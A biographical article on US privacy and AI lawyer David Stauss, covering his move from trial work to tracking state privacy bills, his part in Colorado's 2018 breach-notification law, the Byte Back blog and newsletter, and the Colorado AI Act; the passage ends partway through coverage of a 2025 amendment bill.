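# The career of David Stauss, US privacy and AI lawyer

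## From trial lawyer to privacy lawyer, up to 2019

David M. Stauss is a Denver lawyer who tracks privacy and artificial intelligence bills in US state legislatures and advises businesses on the resulting laws. He left the law firm Husch Blackwell in 2025 and is now a partner at Troutman Pepper Locke, according to Bloomberg Law's *Troutman Pepper Adds Husch Blackwell’s Stauss as Privacy Partner* (2025). Before moving into this field, he was a trial lawyer, mostly for the defense in product liability and injury cases.

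His specialty exists because the states make much of US privacy law. Congress has legislated by sector, with the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covering health plans and many medical providers, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covering financial institutions. During the years described here, Congress passed no general statute for everyone else, and state legislatures acted instead. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, acknowledged in his office's *The Way Forward on Data Privacy and Data Security* (2022) that economists would call this a second-best solution.

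A consumer data privacy law gives a state's residents general rights over the personal data that businesses hold about them, such as the right to see it and have it deleted. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), the first US state law of this kind, also lets Californians tell a business to stop selling their data. It began as a ballot measure, which its backers withdrew after the legislature passed the act.

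Enforcement falls largely to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate a company, sue it or settle with it. *Data Security Best Practices* (2022), from the Colorado Attorney General's Office, gives the example of SEMA Construction, which the office acted against for poor security practices, including the lack of a reasonable policy for destroying data, and for notifying Coloradans of a breach too late.

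### Education and trial work

Stauss has a bachelor's degree, cum laude, from American University and a law degree with highest honors from Rutgers Law School, where he was editor-in-chief of the Rutgers Law Journal. He clerked for Justice James R. Zazzali of the New Jersey Supreme Court. His profiles at Troutman Pepper Locke and Husch Blackwell both list these credentials, but neither they nor his other published biographies give dates for them or name his first employer. He is licensed in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Colorado, but the licenses are also listed without dates, so they don't show where he started or when he moved west.

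The record is more solid from Stauss's time as a partner in Ballard Spahr's Denver office. His biography from that period, National Law Review's *David M. Stauss*, describes a practice in complex business and commercial litigation, mainly product liability, landowner liability and commercial lending. Law360's *David M. Stauss (Denver, CO)* links him to 16 cases at the firm, including a New Mexico case on motor vehicle product liability dated August 2015 and a Wyoming contract case dated April 2018. The Legal 500, a directory that ranks lawyers, recognized him from 2016 to 2018 for product liability and class action work in the automotive and transport field.

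The fullest account of his trials is a list in Husch Blackwell's profile, which gives no dates, client names or firms. Some of these cases may predate Ballard Spahr and some may come after it. According to the list, he:

- won a defense verdict in a product liability class action, and defended a manufacturer before a federal jury against a class of homeowners (possibly the same case);
- won a jury verdict for a landowner in a federal premises liability case, meaning a claim over an injury on the owner's property, and tried another landowner case in Delaware federal court;
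- represented a mutual fund before a Los Angeles jury in a dispute over the breakup of a joint venture;
- acted as lead counsel for an oil refinery in a product liability trial in Denver County Court.

The list also includes matters involving tire manufacturers, an allegedly defective hose, a shareholder dispute and a wrongful death case in Pennsylvania. It does not show how many of these matters reached a verdict.

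According to a ColoradoBIZ magazine profile (Ryckman, 2018), Stauss completed a nine-week volunteer program with the Denver City Attorney's office, where he tried 13 cases, some before a jury and some before a judge alone. The profile accompanied the magazine's list of 25 influential young professionals, and such profiles usually rely on information from the nominee or his firm.

### Into privacy, 2017 and 2018

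By January 2018 he headed Ballard Spahr's privacy and cybersecurity practice in Colorado. The earliest dated record of that work is from spring 2017 and concerns a rule for the financial industry.

In April 2017 the Colorado Division of Securities, which regulates brokers and investment advisers, proposed cybersecurity rules for them. It held a hearing on May 2, took written comments for another week and adopted the final version on May 19. Data Protection Report's *Colorado Division of Securities Adopts Final Cybersecurity Rule* (2017) noted several changes after the comments and hearing. From July 15, firms had to keep written procedures "reasonably designed to ensure cybersecurity" and assess their risks every year. Cybersecurity came first in the Division's *2018 Division of Securities Examination Priorities* (2018), which told firms that examiners would review their procedures.

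Ryckman credits Stauss with insights that helped form these rules. A Ballard Spahr alert on JD Supra, a site that distributes law firms' writing, partly supports this. It says the final rules adopted a number of revisions that the firm and a securities industry association had submitted, but it doesn't name Stauss. His involvement is plausible because he led the Colorado practice, but neither account ties a particular revision to him.

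He next co-wrote Ballard Spahr's *Colorado Privacy & Cybersecurity Handbook*, a reference book published on September 25, 2017. Colorado's rules on personal data were spread across many sources, including the breach notification statute, the computer crime statute, a new law on student data and the securities rules. The Handbook summarized the statutes, regulations and case law in one volume for attorneys, privacy officers and lawmakers. Ryckman called it the first book devoted only to Colorado's privacy and cybersecurity law. Husch Blackwell later called it "definitive" when it was his new employer. Within a year of publication, the legislature had changed the law covered in all of the first chapter and part of the second, and Ballard Spahr posted a note referring readers to a newer article.

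Also in 2017, Stauss founded and chaired the Colorado Cybersecurity Summit, a half-day meeting for specialists from several disciplines. The next year's event, Ballard Spahr's *Colorado Cybersecurity Summit* (2018), was free to attend and already called "annual". The firm has continued to hold an annual Colorado event without him, most recently its *2026 Annual Colorado Privacy Summit* (2026).

On September 18, 2018, Stauss sat on a panel about laws from outside Colorado. It covered the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the new California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which the program called the "California Privacy Protection Act". According to Husch Blackwell's profile, he had followed the CCPA since it was a ballot measure. That is plausible, since he was already watching state bills, but the claim comes from the firm itself.

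### What House Bill 18-1128 requires

Stauss helped with the law that changed the Handbook's first chapter, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 18-1128* (2018). It regulates how organizations protect and dispose of personal information and what they must do after losing control of it. Its title includes "consumer data privacy", but unlike the CCPA, it gives residents no general right to see or delete their data.

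A business that holds personal identifying information about Coloradans must maintain "reasonable security procedures and practices" suited to the kind of information and to the nature and size of the business. If it gives the information to a contractor, it must require the contractor to maintain reasonable security too, unless the business provides the protection itself.

The business must have a written policy for destroying paper and electronic records that contain such information. Once it no longer needs the records, it must shred them, erase them or otherwise make the information unreadable, unless another law requires something different.

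A business that learns of a possible data breach must promptly investigate whether anyone has misused the information or is likely to. Unless it finds that misuse has not occurred and is not likely to, it must notify the affected Coloradans without unreasonable delay and at most 30 days after determining that a breach occurred. The act dates that determination from when there is "sufficient evidence to conclude" that a breach took place. If the breach affected 500 or more Coloradans, the business must also notify the attorney general within the same 30 days. If it has to notify more than 1,000, it must also alert the national credit reporting agencies, unless it is subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Police can ask for a delay when notice would impede a criminal investigation.

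The act defines protected data differently for different duties. The security and disposal duties cover items such as Social Security numbers, passwords, driver's license numbers and biometric data. The notice duty covers a name combined with some of these items, as well as login details and payment card numbers with their access codes. It also covers medical information, which the security and disposal duties do not.

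Organizations that already follow a state or federal regulator's rules on security and disposal satisfy those parts of the act. But when two laws set different notice deadlines, the shorter one controls, so a hospital with up to 60 days under HIPAA has 30 in Colorado. The act places similar duties on government bodies. The attorney general can sue to enforce compliance or to recover direct economic losses.

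The main change was the fixed 30-day deadline. Earlier Colorado law had required only notice "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay". Hutnik (2018) reports in *Colorado Reaches New High with Strict Data Breach Notification Law* that Cole Wist, a Republican sponsor, thought the word "reasonable" was "too subjective and loose". At the time no state had a shorter limit. Florida also set 30 days but allowed 15 more for good cause.

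### His part in the bill

The bill was introduced in the House on January 19, 2018, a few months after the credit bureau Equifax disclosed a breach affecting more than 145 million people. In *Colorado Legislature Continues to Push Privacy and Data Security Legislation*, Stauss reported that Jeff Bridges, the Democratic co-sponsor in the House, named that breach as his motive at a hearing on February 14. Stauss also wrote that states were leading on privacy "in the face of federal inaction" and that his firm had been first in the nation to report the bill.

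The first draft gave businesses seven days to tell the attorney general about a larger breach and 45 days to tell consumers. The Colorado Association of Commerce and Industry's *Capitol Report* (2018) records that the business lobby opposed this version and worked with the sponsors to change it. National Law Review's *Update on Colorado’s Proposed Privacy and Cybersecurity Legislation* (2018), an alert from Ballard Spahr, adds that the 45 days ran from the breach itself, which a company may not discover until much later. The February amendment cut the period for telling consumers to 30 days but counted it from when the company determined that a breach had occurred. It also gave companies 30 days to notify the attorney general. The lobby's governmental affairs council eventually supported the amended bill.

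The bill passed the House 61 to 0 and the Senate 33 to 0, and the governor signed it on May 29, with an effective date of September 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Protections For Consumer Data Privacy* (2018). But Jennifer Anderson, who had handled legislative affairs for the attorney general's office, remembered "a ton of opposition" out of public view, as reported in Law Week Colorado's *Officials From AG’s Office Lend Perspectives on Colorado’s New Cybesecurity Law*. Health care organizations wanted an exemption from the 30-day limit. The sponsors responded by suggesting a three-day limit for everyone, and other industries then pressed the health care organizations to back down.

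Stauss's firms make the largest claims about his role in the law. Ballard Spahr's *Colorado Enacts Groundbreaking Privacy and Cybersecurity Legislation* (2018) credits the attorney general's office with leading the effort. It adds that Stauss and his colleague Gregory Szewczyk helped develop the legislation and that Stauss testified before the House committee. Husch Blackwell goes a little further, saying that he "assisted in drafting" the law as the outside subject-matter expert for the attorney general's office.

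Two publications outside his firms confirm the main part of this account. Law Week Colorado reported that Ballard Spahr, including Stauss, had assisted the attorney general's office and the sponsors "as a neutral party". Cybersecurity Law Report's *Colorado’s Revised Cybersecurity Law Clarifies and Strengthens Existing Requirements* describes him as an outside expert who worked with the office and the sponsors after the bill was introduced, which would mean he helped revise the bill but did not originate it.

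Law Week and Cybersecurity Law Report may both have got their description of Stauss's role from him or his firm, since Law Week was covering a Ballard Spahr event where he moderated the panel and Cybersecurity Law Report was interviewing him. Still, Anderson and a deputy attorney general sat on that panel, which makes it less likely that the role was invented. Neither publication quotes an official on what he did, and none of these accounts identifies a clause he wrote. The claim that he testified before the committee comes only from Ballard Spahr. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB18-1128* (2018) covers the Senate committee's meeting but names no outside witnesses.

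"Neutral" also needs qualifying. Stauss may well have represented no client in the matter, but he was not disinterested. His firm, Ballard Spahr, sold compliance advice to companies that the bill would bind, and in its own February alert it counted itself among the "stakeholders" whose concerns the amendment addressed. The safest reading is that he gave real technical help to the attorney general's office and the sponsors while they revised the bill, though nobody has documented how much.

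Husch Blackwell (2019) announced Stauss's hiring on February 18, 2019, and cited his role in the Colorado law. Law Week Colorado's *Cybersecurity Expert Joins Husch Blackwell* repeated the claim in nearly the same words, so it adds no further confirmation. Stauss told the newspaper that he had been building a privacy practice in Colorado "for a number of years" and saw a chance to expand it nationally. His new job still included commercial litigation and product liability cases for manufacturers and technology companies.

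## Husch Blackwell and the Byte Back blog, 2019 to 2025

Stauss was a partner in Husch Blackwell's Denver office and co-led the firm's privacy team. The firm's hiring announcement described a practice focused on data breaches. He wrote response plans for companies and ran "war-game" exercises to test how they would handle a cyberattack. After a breach, he managed notices in several states at once, appeared before regulators and worked to recover money that clients had lost to wire fraud. He also still did product liability work, and Joseph Orlet, head of the firm's technology, manufacturing and transportation team, welcomed him in the announcement.

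It is unclear how long he kept up that trial work. By July 2025 the overview in his firm biography covered only privacy and cybersecurity.

Accounts differ on whether Stauss led the practice or shared the role, so "co-leader" is the safer description. The hiring announcement uses that title, as does his profile at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which certifies privacy specialists. But a later Husch Blackwell press release, *IAPP Designates David Stauss as Privacy Law Specialist*, says he leads the "Data Privacy & Cybersecurity team". The firm may have divided the work by subject. When Erik Dullea returned from the legal office of the National Security Agency, Husch Blackwell made him head of its cybersecurity practice and a member of the same team. The firm also named the team inconsistently, giving it different titles in two versions of the 2019 announcement.

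Stauss's Husch Blackwell biography lists his privacy work, including several compliance projects, without dates or client names. For a company launching tablet software in the United States, Canada, Europe and Asia, he advised on product design, including how to collect less data, and drafted the privacy policy. Another client wanted to combine data from its customers and make money from it. Stauss analyzed the plan under Canadian federal law and the privacy laws of California, Colorado and Virginia. That project must date from 2021 or later, because Colorado lawmakers introduced their privacy act only in March of that year.

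He also did due diligence, checking companies' privacy practices before clients invested in them. He did this for a global private equity firm that invested millions of dollars in technology start-ups, and he negotiated the start-ups' privacy promises in the contracts. In one emergency, after a former employee unlawfully accessed a third party's database, Stauss advised the client on running an investigation under legal privilege, notifying the police, hiring forensic experts and suing the former employee. He represented another client in a data breach class action that ended in a settlement, which the firm calls "favorable" without giving the terms.

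### Who started Byte Back

His most visible work was on Byte Back, the firm's blog on privacy and data security, which he edited but did not found. The earliest known post, Byte Back's *IG Perspective* (2015), dates from July 2015, more than three years before he joined the firm and at about the time he was handling cases for Ballard Spahr. The blog may be older, and it is unclear who started it.

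The blog's original subject was information governance, meaning how an organization keeps, uses, protects and disposes of its records. The July 2015 post warned that companies adding social media features to their internal websites might have to preserve messages posted there for a lawsuit, even if an outside host stored them. In December, Byte Back's *Information Governance in 2015* (2015) reviewed the year in privacy, data security, records management and litigation, and briefly called state breach notification laws a "crazy quilt". Other posts that winter covered federal health privacy audits and the Federal Trade Commission's settlement with the Wyndham hotel group, and one was a comic interview with a company's fictional "Manager of Money".

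Husch Blackwell's biography calls Stauss the editor of the blog but does not say he founded it. Neither the biography nor his IAPP profile says when he became editor, but he was writing about state bills within weeks of joining the firm. In spring 2019 he reported for Byte Back on a Washington privacy bill that had passed the state senate and on changes to Nevada's law on online privacy notices. He also followed a Texas bill that the state House passed on May 7, after amendments removed all the privacy rights it would have given residents.

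These posts were useful mainly to lawyers and compliance staff, and they gave weight to businesses' concerns. One covered AB 1035, a California bill to tie the CCPA's "reasonable security" requirement to published federal standards. Lawmakers dropped that language after the post came out. In an update, Stauss wrote that businesses now had little guidance on how to show that their security was reasonable, though they faced substantial penalties. He added that a court might find the requirement too vague to enforce, and noted that Ohio had already passed a law California could have copied.

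### How the bill tracking grew

In January 2023 Byte Back announced its fourth year of tracking state privacy bills and its third year of weekly updates, which means the tracking began in 2020 and the weekly updates in 2021. The post titles in the blog's index are consistent with these dates. The index includes an analysis of a single Nebraska bill from 2020, then a series of reports on the "Status of Proposed CCPA-Like State Privacy Legislation" from spring 2021, nearly all dated on Mondays.

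The blog also had a state legislation tracker, a map that linked to proposed bills and showed how far each had advanced. Stauss's biography lists the first tracker on February 18, 2021, and a new one each January from 2022 to 2025. Weekly posts reported the latest changes, and the blog filed each post under the states it covered.

By early 2022 the weekly posts opened with a "Keypoint", a sentence or two on the main news. One published on JD Supra that February listed new bills in Georgia, Hawaii and Oklahoma, a committee vote in Indiana and hearings in three other states. When a legislature passed a major bill, Stauss usually wrote a separate post on its unusual provisions and linked to a comparison with the existing state laws.

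The blog's scope widened each year. In 2022 it added bills on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, and on data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. In 2023 it added children's privacy, health data, automated tools for employment decisions and algorithmic discrimination. The last two topics brought Stauss close to AI regulation before the Colorado AI Act existed. The blog also introduced separate trackers for children's privacy and biometric bills in 2023.

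The updates followed the legislative calendar. The 23 updates in 2023 ran from January, when many legislatures convene, to June 19, when most had adjourned. The last one listed the bills still pending. The posts appeared under Stauss's name but used "we" throughout, so colleagues may have shared the work.

Byte Back's running count of state consumer data privacy laws depended on its view of which laws belonged in the category. In May 2023 it wrote that Texas would be the tenth state with such a law. That count left out Florida, although a weekly update earlier that month had reported that the Florida legislature passed a "consumer data privacy bill". The Texas post counted "broad" bills, and Florida's was presumably too narrow.

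Bills could also change quickly. A conference committee, which settles differences between the two chambers' versions of a bill, rewrote parts of the Texas bill shortly before it passed, so Stauss warned readers that summaries written before May 28 might be out of date.

### One update, and one bill

Byte Back's weekly update of April 24, 2023 is typical. It opened with the news that the Montana and Tennessee legislatures had passed consumer data privacy bills and that Washington's had passed the My Health My Data Act. Before giving details, it pointed readers to the three trackers, cautioned that its contents were "time-sensitive and subject to change", and suggested subscribing or following on social media between posts.

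Stauss also wrote a separate post about Montana. He noted that this was the first time a Republican-controlled legislature had passed a bill close to Connecticut's, which he considered one of the strongest. He pointed out that Montana's bill would apply to businesses handling the data of 50,000 consumers instead of the usual 100,000, presumably because the state has fewer people.

Stauss began tracking the Washington bill, for example, when lawmakers introduced it in early January, and he published a detailed analysis after it passed the state House in mid-March. The March 27 update noted further progress. The April 10 update reported that the Senate had passed the bill, and discussed its definition of "consumer health data" and its private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company instead of leaving enforcement to the state.

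The legislature completed passage on April 17. Bills often need this extra step because the second chamber has amended the text and the first must agree to the changes. Indiana's House passed an amended version of that state's privacy bill on April 11, and the Senate accepted it two days later. Governor Jay Inslee signed the Washington act on April 27, and the signing was the top item in the next weekly update.

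When the bill passed, Stauss predicted that it would be "a transformative privacy law for the United States", citing the right to sue, the strict consent rules and its coverage of businesses of every size. After the signing, he looked at how Washington courts had handled similar consumer claims and concluded that plaintiffs would have to prove that the violation had caused actual damage to their business or property. That would make it hard for people to sue if they had lost control of their health data but had not lost money.

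### Interviews, webinars and a portal for clients

Stauss also hosted a podcast, *Data Privacy Unlocked*, on how US privacy law develops. According to its Podchaser listing, 15 of the first 19 episodes, up to spring 2023, featured state legislators who were writing privacy bills, including both Republicans and Democrats. Most of their bills had not become law by then.

James Maroney, the Connecticut senator who was the main author of his state's privacy act, appeared twice, first to discuss his earlier bill and then the law itself. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, gave background on how his office was writing the rules under the Colorado Privacy Act. While his bill was still moving through the legislature, Giovanni Capriglione of Texas explained how he had drafted it. Stauss also hosted Maureen Mahoney of the advocacy group Consumer Reports.

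Another returning guest was Joseph Duball, who covered the same bills for the IAPP. According to the podcast's description of an early episode, nobody had followed state privacy legislation more closely than Duball in 2021.

Stauss and his colleagues gave webinars for companies that had to comply with privacy laws. In June 2019 they covered the CCPA and pending and failed amendments to it. As more states passed privacy laws, Byte Back announced sessions on Connecticut's new act, Colorado's draft and final rules, California's revised regulations and, in September 2023, the laws that several states had passed that year. The later webinars dealt increasingly with regulations, which often detail what a statute requires.

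Most of this material was free, and it also advertised the firm. In February 2024 the firm introduced Byte Back+, a password-protected portal for clients only, with the state laws and regulations in one place, comparison charts, checklists, recordings and slides. Some new work then went straight to the portal, such as a 25-minute webinar by Stauss on Maryland's privacy act. Non-clients could still read the weekly updates. The twelfth of the 2024 session, published on LexBlog's *Byte Back* in April, covered a Nebraska bill. That December the firm launched Byte Back AI, a paid newsletter on AI bills. It has continued the Byte Back blog since Stauss left.

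### The Connecticut work groups

According to his Husch Blackwell biography, in 2022 and 2023 Stauss also belonged to the work groups for the Connecticut Data Privacy Act and for later amendments on children's privacy, as an outside subject-matter expert for the sponsors.

The firm is the only source for this claim. It is plausible because the dates fit. The Connecticut legislature passed the act on April 28, 2022, and Maroney's bill on health data and children's privacy about a year later. Stauss also knew Maroney well enough to interview him twice, although he interviewed many legislators he is not said to have advised. The firm somewhat overstated Stauss's part in Colorado's 2018 breach law, and it may have done the same here. A list of the groups' members or a statement from Maroney would settle whether Stauss took part. Showing what he contributed would require drafts or minutes, and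 the biography does not mention any provision that he proposed.

One could reasonably object to such a role because Stauss earned his living from businesses that these laws regulate, and those businesses have a stake in whom a law exempts, how it defines personal data and who may sue. A lawyer can see those questions from his clients' side even when he isn't representing one of them. As with the Colorado breach law, Stauss also stood to gain from the demand for compliance advice.

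On the other hand, sponsors need someone who can tell them how companies will read a clause and whether it conflicts with other states' laws, which few people knew as well as Stauss did. The objection is also weaker if the groups included consumer advocates than if a business lawyer advised the sponsors alone. Neither Stauss nor Maroney is known to have replied to it.

There is little sign in the outcome that he weakened the Connecticut act. Montana's legislature later used similar provisions, which suggests that lawmakers elsewhere found them workable. Byte Back called the act "a strong consumer-oriented data privacy bill" and in 2023 ranked it among the strongest in the country, but this is weaker evidence because he edited the blog and had reportedly helped with the law.

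### What his certifications and rankings measure

Stauss had already passed the IAPP's exams on US privacy law and privacy technology when he joined Husch Blackwell, and by 2025 he had also passed its exam on European privacy law. The IAPP also named him a Privacy Law Specialist, a title accredited by the American Bar Association. Candidates must be admitted to a state bar, pass the US law exam and one other, and meet an experience requirement. The title is good evidence that he knows the field, though it doesn't measure the quality of his advice.

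He also writes for the IAPP's publication, The Privacy Advisor, speaks regularly at its conferences and joined its publications advisory board in 2023. The praise from the IAPP's president in the firm's press release therefore came from an organization he works with, though that has no bearing on the exams.

Chambers and Partners, a directory of lawyers, has included Stauss in its national privacy rankings since 2023. Its rankings reflect reputation and are based largely on interviews with clients and other lawyers. Law firms usually suggest many of the clients. One interviewee called Stauss "super-knowledgeable and responsive". The Legal 500, which had earlier recognized his product liability work, recommended him for cyber law in 2025.

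JD Supra, whose awards measure readership, named Stauss a top author on cybersecurity in 2019, his first year at the firm, and its leading author on data privacy in 2022 and 2023. He clearly had an audience, though by publishing weekly updates for half the year he also gave readers far more to read than most lawyers do.

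## The turn to AI legislation, 2024 to mid-2025

By 2023, Stauss's privacy updates already covered bills on algorithmic discrimination and automated hiring tools. On February 14, 2024, his blog, Byte Back, began a separate series on AI bills. The first post, *AI Legislation Update* (2024), counted 13 states with bills on algorithmic discrimination and six that had introduced or enacted bills on AI in employment. One Hawaii bill would have banned AI products unless a new state office had received proof that they were safe, and a New York bill would have required licenses for high-risk AI. Oklahoma and Rhode Island were considering milder bills that required yearly impact assessments but also let individuals sue.

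Byte Back added an AI map to its privacy trackers at about the same time. Stauss and his colleagues then wrote new posts every three or four weeks. *AI Legislation Update* (Davis, Malugade and Stauss, 2024) reported in April that the Connecticut Senate had passed an algorithmic discrimination bill and that a similar bill had cleared a Colorado committee. The firm, Husch Blackwell, had launched an AI practice group on February 27, citing "tremendous interest" from clients (Husch Blackwell, 2024).

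The move from privacy to AI was short, partly because the same legislators were making it. Kirk Cullimore, who wrote Utah's consumer data privacy law, also sponsored the AI bill that Utah enacted in March 2024. Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of the Colorado Senate, said on a March 7 panel at Stauss's firm that the AI bill he was drafting would follow parts of Connecticut's, as Byte Back's *AI Legislation Update* (2024) noted later that month. He introduced the bill on April 10.

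### The multistate work group

Connecticut's bill came from Senator James Maroney, who wanted states to agree on common AI concepts and definitions before they passed separate laws. Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers* reports that he said lawmakers had heard "loud and clear" that technology companies disliked a patchwork. The working group began meeting in September 2023 with more than 60 legislators, and by October 2024 it had over 200 members from at least 45 states.

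The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, convened the group and ran its meetings. Maroney chaired a bipartisan steering committee that chose the topics. Its members included Rodriguez, Giovanni Capriglione of Texas and Maureen Mahoney, by then an official at the California Privacy Protection Agency. Maroney, Capriglione and Mahoney had all been guests on Stauss's podcast.

Husch Blackwell says that Stauss was a member of this group in 2024, and Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) repeated the claim when it hired him. Neither firm says what he did there, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the group's rules. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) described membership as open to state legislators, other state officials and their staff. Outside experts could join the open sessions, but only lawmakers and staff could attend the closed ones. Stauss was a partner at a private law firm, so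 he most likely took part as an outside expert, unless the rules were looser in the first year.

His contribution is undocumented, and there may never be a public record of it because participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets them use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

The group did not write its own bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, it did not aim to advance particular policies, though members could file bills on their own. After the group had met seven times, Maroney and Rodriguez coordinated the drafting of their bills and sent an early text to interested parties before the 2024 sessions opened, Byte Back (2024) reported. Maroney's bill died in the Connecticut House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Rodriguez's bill, which largely followed Maroney's, became the Colorado AI Act.

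Late in 2024 more than 60 of the group's members signed an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, which warned of bias and inaccuracy in AI and said that one member's model bill did not imply endorsement by the others. National Law Review nevertheless described a Virginia bill, which the governor vetoed in March 2025, as based partly on a model bill that the group had developed.

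Opponents of state AI laws then attacked the think tank. In February 2025 its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, denied that it was trying to import European-style regulation or that government grants paid for its work with the group. He said that over 90 percent of its funding came from the private sector, which addressed the charge about public money but would hardly reassure anyone worried about corporate influence. He also withdrew the think tank from the group to protect its reputation for being non-partisan.

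### What the Colorado AI Act required

Governor Jared Polis signed the act "with reservations" on May 17, 2024, according to MultiState's *Colorado Proposes Narrowing of Landmark AI Law*. Its original effective date was February 1, 2026, but lawmakers postponed it twice and then replaced it before it took effect, according to Crowell & Moring's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

Most of the act concerned high-risk systems. An AI system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a person got any of the following, or on its cost or terms: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. Before passage, legislators dropped criminal justice from this list and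 removed a section on general-purpose AI models from the bill.

The act aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of a protected trait such as age, race, sex or disability. It required developers, who make or substantially modify a system, and deployers, who use it, to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of such discrimination. If they met the act's specific requirements, the law presumed they had taken reasonable care unless the state showed otherwise.

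Suppose a software company sells a program that scores job applications, and a large Denver retailer interviews only the top scorers. The program is a substantial factor in deciding who gets a chance at a job, so it is high-risk. The software company is the developer and the retailer is the deployer. (If the retailer used the program only to schedule interviews, it would probably fall outside the definition.)

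The software company must tell the retailer what the program is for, which uses would be harmful, what kind of data it was trained on, and how the company tested it for discrimination. It must also supply what the retailer needs to assess the program's impact. The company must summarize on its website the high-risk systems it sells and how it manages their risks.

The retailer must have a risk management program, complete an impact assessment and publish a statement on its website about the high-risk systems it uses. It must tell applicants that it is using the scoring program. If it turns someone down, it must give that person information about the decision and a chance to appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Certain small businesses must still notify applicants and offer appeals, but are exempt from the risk management program, the assessment and the website statement.

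If the retailer discovered that the program had unlawfully marked down older applicants, it would have 90 days to notify the attorney general. If the software company learned of the problem, it would have 90 days to tell the attorney general and every other known customer using the program. A rejected applicant could not sue under the act, because only the attorney general could enforce it. The retailer would have a defense if it had found and fixed the violation itself and otherwise followed a recognized framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

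A business offering an AI system meant to interact with consumers, such as a chatbot, had to tell them they were interacting with AI unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. This duty applied even if the system was not high-risk.

### How he explained it

On June 4, 2024, Husch Blackwell's privacy and AI team gave a webinar, "Analyzing the Colorado AI Act", which Stauss's biography lists. In its announcement, the firm called Colorado the first state to address AI broadly in "high-risk processing activities". No transcript is known, so the analysis that the blog Byte Back published in May, after the bill passed but before the governor signed it, is the better guide to his reading of the act. Stauss edited the blog, though colleagues may have helped write the analysis.

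The analysis called the bill "anti-discrimination legislation" at its core. The bill was narrower than a general AI law, since a hiring program could be inaccurate or useless without breaching the duty of care. The analysis explained that the drafters had tied the presumption and the defense to precautions so that companies would act before harm occurred. It also compared the long wait before the bill's effective date with the period before the CCPA took effect, when California legislators amended that law several times. Colorado had likewise set up a task force to consider changes.

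The analysis concluded that it "remains to be seen" whether the bill struck the right balance between innovation and consumer protection. It noted that some advocates thought the bill too weak and others thought it went too far.

This reticence is typical of his AI work at Husch Blackwell. The judgments he and his colleagues made were mostly about how a bill compared with others. For example, an April 2025 article listed under his name called a new Kentucky law perhaps the most far-reaching in the country on a state's own use of AI, and noted that it came from Republicans in a year when their party was pushing to deregulate. Neither this opinion about the law's importance nor his help to lawmakers amounts to a statement that governments should regulate AI.

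He took the same approach to California, where regulators were writing rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" under the CCPA. On November 8, 2024, the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency voted to begin formal rulemaking, and Stauss recorded a webinar summarizing the draft. The draft would have required businesses to give people notice and let them opt out of some automated decisions. It covered résumé-screening tools, so a California employer using the program in the Denver example might have had to comply with both these rules and separate ones that the state's Civil Rights Council was preparing.

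Byte Back AI's *December 23, 2024* (2024) compared the two drafts in a chart by Carol Barrera. The privacy draft focused on control over personal information, while the civil rights draft called for bias audits and four years of records. The same issue reported that many public commenters objected to the cost of the privacy agency's draft and thought the legislature should act instead.

### Byte Back AI

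That issue was the first of Byte Back AI, the firm's weekly newsletter on state AI bills and regulations. The first two issues were free, but from January 6, 2025, only paying subscribers could read the newsletter. Byte Back explained the charge in its first privacy update of the year, saying that legislators had filed nearly 500 AI bills in 2024 and that tracking them took "significant resources". The free blog continued to cover privacy bills. By May, subscriptions started at $50 a month, according to Byte Back.

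The work was surely demanding, since the newsletter's chart already covered more than 300 bills in over 40 states by mid-February. But the number of bills also created a commercial opportunity, because it made the information more valuable to companies that had to keep up.

Each Monday subscribers got a state-by-state update, the bill chart, summaries of important hearings and a longer "special feature". The first paid issue compared ten key definitions in the Colorado act with those in Capriglione's Texas bill. Later features covered Montana's Right to Compute Act and New York's law on pricing algorithms. Subscribers could also watch webinars. Byte Back AI's *Webinar Update on Proposed AI Bills* (2025) announced a February 18 webinar by Stauss and his colleague Fred Sager. At the time, the year's count was close to 200 bills.

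Stauss and Fred Sager both worked on the newsletter. Byte Back AI's author page for Sager lists the issues from December to mid-March, and its page for Stauss lists those from the end of March to July 21. Stauss's firm biography also lists the two free issues among his own posts.

The hearing summaries were probably the hardest part to find elsewhere. The first issue covered a December 20 meeting of Colorado's AI task force, where two witnesses disagreed sharply. The Colorado Technology Association wanted clearer definitions and a chance for companies to fix violations before facing penalties. It also wanted consumers to take complaints to the attorney general instead of appealing to the company. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wanted stronger impact assessments and fewer exemptions, and wanted local district attorneys to be able to enforce the law too. The newsletter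 described both positions at length without endorsing either.

The task force never resolved the dispute. After the last hearing on January 31, Byte Back AI's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report* said the task force had found "little to agree on".

### The attempt to amend the act

On April 28, 2025, nine days before the end of the session, Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone introduced SB 318 to amend the act. The bill showed only the sections it would change, which made it hard to see the effect on the law as a whole. The next day, Byte Back AI published a redline for subscribers that marked every proposed change in the full text of the act. The redline was probably more useful than a summary for a company planning its compliance.

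A day later, Stauss, Dolen and Pinto (2025), in *Analyzing the Colorado AI Act Proposed Amendments*, explained the main changes. SB 318 would have redefined algorithmic discrimination as the use of an AI system that results in a violation of an existing local, state or federal anti-discrimination law, which they considered narrower than the act's definition. The bill would also have narrowed the meaning of a consequential decision. Byte Back made the opening of the article available to everyone and the rest only to subscribers.

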